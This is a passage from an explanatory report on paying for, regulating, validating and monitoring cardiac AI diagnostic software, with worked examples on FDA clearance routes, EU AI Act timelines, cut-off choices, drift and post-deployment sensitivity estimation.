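The arrangement may also change. Ropes & Gray's *CMS Issues Proposed Calendar Year 2027 Payment Rules* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal for a separate payment category, "Software as a Medical Service". According to Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), the category would cover 36 billing codes and move 21 of them to new payment groups at close to their 2026 rates. CMS proposed this as an interim step and has not yet settled on a long-term way to set prices.

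A fee for each assessment rewards hospitals for running the software often, whether or not anyone acts on the result. In EAGLE, AI led to about one extra diagnosis per 200 patients. At $136 per patient, an insurer would spend about $27,200 on assessments for each extra diagnosis, before paying for any scans or treatment. The figure could be lower for Medicare's patients, who are older and more likely to have a low LVEF. It would rise if hospitals repeated the assessment with every new ECG. Paying only when a flagged patient receives a confirmatory scan would give hospitals a reason to follow up, but could also encourage unnecessary scans.

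Savings depend on the same follow-up. Kelshiker and colleagues estimate in their protocol that the health service saves £2,500 when doctors diagnose heart failure in the community rather than during a hospital admission. TRICORDER found no shift towards community diagnosis, so it gives no evidence that the stethoscope saved this money.

Companies' forecasts often assume that doctors will follow up. *AI Could Help ID Hidden Heart Failure Nine Months Earlier* (Hodson, 2026) reports an analysis of EchoGo Heart Failure, a program that checks echocardiograms for heart failure with a normal LVEF. The analysis predicts savings of about $1,800 per patient and 477 lives saved per 10,000 patients over five years. It used real patients' records, but the earlier diagnoses and their benefits were modeled. If doctors acted on only half of the program's correct flags, as they did with EAGLE's alerts, and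 the benefit fell in proportion, the savings would drop to about $900 per patient, while the hospital would still pay for every analysis.

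## What must be shown before a model goes live, and what must be watched afterwards?

Regulators check an AI product before a company can sell it, but they do not check how well it works in each hospital that buys it. The hospital has to test the product on its own patients before relying on it, then keep checking it for as long as it is in use. In the United States, a cardiac AI product can reach the market with one study of stored recordings if it is similar enough to a product already on sale. The European Union has passed extra rules for AI in medical devices, but they will not apply until August 2028.

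### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. By law, any new kind of device starts in class III, the highest, and needs the most demanding review. The Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), an FDA order about software that measures LVEF, explains how companies can avoid that review. If nothing similar is on the market, the company can file a "De Novo" request. The FDA then writes rules for that kind of product and moves it to a lower class if the rules make it reasonably safe and effective. Other companies can then use the quicker 510(k) route by showing that their product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate.

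About 97% of authorised AI devices took the 510(k) route, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide. One of them is the commercial version of the Mayo network. The FDA (2023) received the application on 5 September 2023 and cleared the software on 28 September. The predicate was Viz HCM, which is designed to detect thickened heart muscle. Both products analyse a 12-lead ECG and suggest further tests, but Viz HCM's accuracy is not evidence that the Mayo software can detect a low LVEF.

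The company, Anumana, therefore also submitted the four-site study that Carter and colleagues later published. It had set a target of 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. The software reached 84.5% sensitivity and 83.6% specificity on the ECGs it accepted. Including the rejected ECGs lowers sensitivity to 76.5%, which would have missed the target.

The clearance covers adults at risk of heart failure and excludes ECGs with a paced rhythm. Under the clearance, doctors should not use a negative result to rule out further tests in a high-risk patient. A hospital that ran the software on every routine ECG could therefore go beyond the use the FDA reviewed.

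In April 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared Anumana's software for cardiac amyloidosis, in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart. The predicate this time was a later version of the low-LVEF software. In a study of 25,525 stored records from four health systems, sensitivity was 78.9% and specificity 91.2%, above the targets of 75% and 80%. Accuracy varied significantly between health systems and was lowest at one with many hereditary cases.

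The software's stated purpose is to help doctors detect amyloidosis earlier. But for each patient with the disease, the researchers used the ECG and echocardiogram closest to the date of diagnosis. The study therefore shows that the software can recognise amyloidosis at about the time doctors do. Results from scans and ECGs taken months or years before diagnosis would be stronger evidence that it can help doctors detect the disease earlier.

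### How much evidence is public?

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 154 in the cardiovascular category. More products than that are for the heart, because the FDA files some heart-imaging software under radiology, including the LVEF software in the 2026 order.

IntuitionLabs also reports a study of 691 AI devices from all specialties, 70 of them cardiovascular. The study found randomised trials cited for only 1.6% of the devices and effects on patients' health reported for fewer than 1%. Companies recalled 5.8%, or about 40, mostly because of software faults. The rates for cardiovascular devices alone could be higher or lower.

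These figures cover only public information, and the FDA cautions that its summaries leave out most of what companies submit. Its 2023 summary for the low-LVEF software gives a retrospective study as the clinical evidence, although the EAGLE trial had tested the Mayo network two years earlier. A hospital should therefore ask the company for trials of its software and check which version each one used.

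A regulator can also authorise a use before specialists consider it established. In July 2026, nearly three years after that clearance, Rech still described predicting left ventricular dysfunction from ECGs as largely investigational.

Public information about harm from cardiac AI is scarce. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a log of updates, lists recalls and alerts for heart pumps and catheters between June and late September 2026, but no headline names an AI-ECG or AI echocardiography product. This is only weak reassurance, because a low LVEF that a model misses is much harder to notice than a heart pump that stops.

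In April 2026, the FDA refused to exempt some radiology detection and triage programs from 510(k) review, partly because of the limits of monitoring them after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (2026).

### Updates agreed in advance

A company normally needs a new 510(k) clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the company describes future updates and the tests they must pass in its original application. The FDA reviews the plan, and the company can then release those updates without applying again. In 2025, 30 of 295 newly cleared AI devices (10.2%) had such a plan.

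The Federal Register order requires a company that sells imaging software with a plan for updates to test it on data independent of the training data, with enough patients in each important group to estimate accuracy and its margin of error. The label must give the current accuracy, the situations in which the software may fail, a version history and how users will learn of changes. A hospital can use this information to check whether an update applies to its own scanners and patients.

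Anumana's plan for the amyloidosis software allows two kinds of update. The first would make the software more accurate. At least 20% of the validation data for each such update must be new, and sensitivity, specificity and the lower ends of their 95% intervals must all be higher than in the previous version. The second would add new ECG machines, on which the software must do better than it did on its worst machine in the original study.

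These rules block an update that is clearly worse overall, but they are less reliable for confirming an improvement. The published criteria set no minimum gain, so a new version that was exactly as accurate as the old one could pass by chance. Its measured sensitivity and specificity would each be higher about half the time, and both would be higher about one time in four. The criteria also apply to overall accuracy, so a version could pass even if it did worse in patients over 80.

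The FDA's broader January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is on the agency's list of guidance still to be finalised. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI.

### The European rules

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation covers diagnostic software. Most such products need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that reviews the company's clinical evidence. The company must also keep collecting evidence after the product goes on sale.

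The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body's approval. Companies will have to manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical records, and design the product so that a person can oversee it. Hospitals will have to assign trained people to that oversight, monitor the system, and suspend it if it appears dangerous.

None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. The law firm Cooley explains that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm CMS confirms that the later date applies to medical devices.

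The duties could change again before then. Taylor Wessing (2026) describes a European Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make the medical-device rules the main framework for these products. The AI Act exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. That gives companies a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even when an update would help patients.

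### Testing on local patients

In *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, Ngwu (2026) proposes what a hospital should do before it switches on a model, using the example of an AI-ECG model that detects a weak left ventricle. This is one doctor's proposal, and the paper reports no results. The hospital would first check that its ECG machines and data connections work with the exact version of the model it plans to use. It would then test the model on local patients and measure accuracy in each important group, calibration, and the number of echocardiograms needed to confirm one case.

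This test needs a fair number of patients. If a hospital has 2,000 stored ECGs with matching echocardiograms, and 8% of the patients had a low LVEF, a measured sensitivity of 84.5% would be based on 160 cases. The true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 79% to 90%.

Stored recordings also cannot show whether the live connection works. A hospital can check this with a silent trial, in which the model analyses new ECGs but nobody treating the patients sees the output. Staff can count how many ECGs the software rejects, how many it flags, and how many flagged patients already have a diagnosis or a scan booked.

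The control group in the Taiwanese inpatient trial is a close equivalent with published results. Its doctors did not receive the alerts but still ordered echocardiograms for 248 of the 583 flagged patients, so the hospital could have worked out that scanning the rest would require another 335.

That forecast would have been far too high, because the alerts did not lead to more scans. A silent trial measures how the model performs in a hospital, but not how doctors will respond to it. The hospital then needs a small live trial before it can plan its staffing.

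### A cut-off that fits the scans available

A hospital also has to decide how many flagged patients it can follow up. The table uses a hypothetical model with an AUROC of 0.93, applied to 10,000 adults, 200 of whom have a low LVEF.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases flagged | People flagged | Scans per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 86% | 168 | 1,540 | 9.2 |
| Middle | 67% | 95% | 134 | 624 | 4.7 |
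| High | 47% | 98.5% | 94 | 241 | 2.6 |

The low cut-off looks best if the hospital can scan every patient flagged. But if it has only 650 spare scans, it could scan just 42% of those flagged at the low cut-off, and would find about 71 cases if it chose patients without regard to their scores. With the middle cut-off, it could scan all 624 flagged patients and find 134 cases, nearly twice as many, because the scans would go to the patients with the highest scores.

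Some products do not allow this choice. Anumana's amyloidosis software returns only a yes or a no, so a hospital that gets too many flags would have to run it on fewer patients. The hospital could start with those at highest risk, but would then need to check the software's accuracy again in that group.

### The American Heart Association's testing lab

Small hospitals may lack the patients or statisticians for a thorough local test. The American Heart Association's AI Assessment Lab evaluates heart and stroke software for them, using patient records and images from the company Dandelion Health. An outside panel of specialists advises the lab, which assesses a product's accuracy and its likely effects on patients, costs and workflow.

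Its report on EchoGo Heart Failure, the program that checks echocardiograms for heart failure with a normal LVEF, shows how much such an evaluation can cover. Hodson reports that the program could have identified the disease an average of 263 days earlier in patients whose diagnosis was delayed. For every 10,000 patients over five years, the analysis predicts 406 fewer hospital admissions, 501 fewer readmissions and 564 fewer emergency visits, as well as the 477 lives saved.

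These benefits are modelled and have not been observed. They depend on doctors acting on the flags and on earlier treatment working. The predicted benefit is one life saved for every 21 patients, which would be a very large effect for a diagnostic program, and a trial would have to confirm it.

Ultromics, which makes EchoGo, announced the results. The association's investment fund has put money into Ultromics, though the association says the lab operates independently of the fund. A hospital could use the lab's accuracy results to decide which products to consider, but it would still have to test the chosen product on its own machines.

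### Why a working model gets worse

A deployed model's accuracy can drift because its surroundings change while the model usually stays the same. New ECG machines can change the input overnight, as the filter settings in Carter and colleagues' study suggest. New treatments have a slower effect. Suppose 30 of every 100 flagged patients have a low LVEF, and a new drug restores normal pumping in a third of them but leaves the ECG unchanged. The model still flags all 100, so its positive predictive value falls from 30% to 20%.

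A well-known example from before deep learning is EuroSCORE, a 1990s formula that predicts a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery. As surgery became safer, the formula increasingly overestimated the risk, and its developers published a new version in 2012.

A model can also change the data that a hospital uses to judge it. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death for a group of patients and alerts their doctors, who then treat them more carefully, and 8% die. The model now appears to overestimate the risk, even though 10% was right for patients treated without the alert. If the hospital lowers the prediction to 8% and sends alerts only above 9%, these patients lose the extra attention and their risk returns to 10%.

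Comparing patients with and without alerts would show the program's effect only if the alerts were randomly assigned. Doctors may be unwilling to withhold alerts once they believe that alerts save lives. If a hospital records what doctors did after each alert, analysts are less likely to mistake a prevented death for a false alarm.

### Monitoring when most answers are missing

Lucki and colleagues report that European heart-imaging and nuclear-medicine societies call for continuous monitoring after deployment. The simplest checks need no diagnoses. If a model usually flags 150 of 1,000 ECGs a week, nearly all weekly counts will fall between about 127 and 173 if only chance is at work. A jump to 200 would stand out within days. It could mean a faulty input or sicker patients, so staff should compare the counts from each machine.

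Checking accuracy takes longer because the echocardiograms come later. A hospital should judge only flags that are old enough for the scan to have taken place, such as those from at least 90 days ago. Many of last week's flags would seem to be false alarms only because the patients are still waiting for their scans. A hospital can't fully check a prediction of death within five years until the five years have passed, and by then it may have replaced the model.

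Missed cases are the hardest to count, because doctors have less reason to scan patients whom the model did not flag. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients. Doctors scan 500 of those and find 150 with a low LVEF. They also scan 450 of the other 9,000 for unrelated reasons and find 9 more. Counting only known cases gives a sensitivity of 150/159, or 94%. This is misleading because doctors scanned half of the flagged patients but only one in 20 of the rest.

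To correct for this, the hospital can scan a random sample of unflagged patients and calculate

sensitivity = (F × f) ÷ (F × f + U × u)

Here F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged patients, and f and u are the shares of each group's scanned patients who have the disease. If 3 of 300 randomly sampled unflagged patients have a low LVEF, u is 1%. The estimate is then 300 cases among flagged patients and 90 among unflagged patients, which gives a sensitivity of 77%.

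With only 3 cases in the sample, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 54% to 94%. The hospital can narrow this range by combining several years of samples, or by scanning more of the patients who scored just below the cut-off and giving each less weight. The formula also assumes that flagged patients who had a scan resemble those who did not, so f is too high if doctors scanned the patients most likely to have the condition.

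### Who can switch the model off?

Ngwu recommends that each model have a named clinical owner and an oversight group, with the authority to restrict, pause or withdraw it. They would keep a record of the version in use and reassess the model after any change to the software, the machines or the patients. Ngwu also recommends that a hospital not start using a model if nobody knows who will receive the alerts or if it lacks the capacity for confirmatory tests.

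The framework leaves the numerical limits to the hospital. Suppose the local test led the hospital to expect a low LVEF in 45 of every 150 scans of flagged patients. One possible rule is to pause the model if fewer than 30 of the last 150 scans show one. If the model were still working as expected, this rule would pause it wrongly at well under 1% of checks. If the true rate had halved, the rule would pause the model about 95% of the time. Collecting 150 scans could take months, however, so the owner also needs the weekly counts to detect a sudden fault.

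Pausing an AI-ECG is fairly easy because doctors can return to ordinary care. Pausing software that drafts echocardiogram reports is harder if the hospital has reduced its sonographers' hours since adopting it. Such a hospital would need a plan for producing the reports without AI.

### What would the checklists have caught?

Ngwu's framework builds on several earlier lists. TRIPOD+AI covers the reporting of studies that develop or test prediction models, and DECIDE-AI covers the first small studies in live care. FUTURE-AI is a set of principles for trustworthy AI: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* (2022) turns similar ideas into questions, such as whether the data came from more than one centre, who monitors the tool and how often.

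The table matches each list to problems that arose in cardiac AI studies.

| List | Problems it could have exposed | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Unclear splits between training and test patients; missing calibration results | A faulty connection in one hospital |
| FUTURE-AI | Reliance on the recording device in PTB-XL; ECGs rejected because of a filter setting | Doctors who ignore correct alerts |
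| DECIDE-AI | The app, the pairing and the manual typing that TRICORDER's stethoscope required | Slow drift after the study ends |
| Ngwu's framework | EAGLE alerts sent to the wrong doctor; too few scans for the number of flags; drift | Errors in patients who never have a scan |

TRIPOD+AI would probably have helped readers most with the oldest problem, inflated test scores, because a study that has to explain how it split its data gives readers a chance to spot data leakage. It would not have stopped anyone from publishing the scores. DECIDE-AI and Ngwu's framework are more useful to a hospital about to buy a finished product, because they deal with the people who will use it.

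Even a correct warning may have no effect, as happened with the warning in TRICORDER's protocol that doctors might stop using the stethoscope. A list of questions can prevent such a failure only if someone acts on the answers, for example by delaying the launch until the software can write its results directly into the health record.
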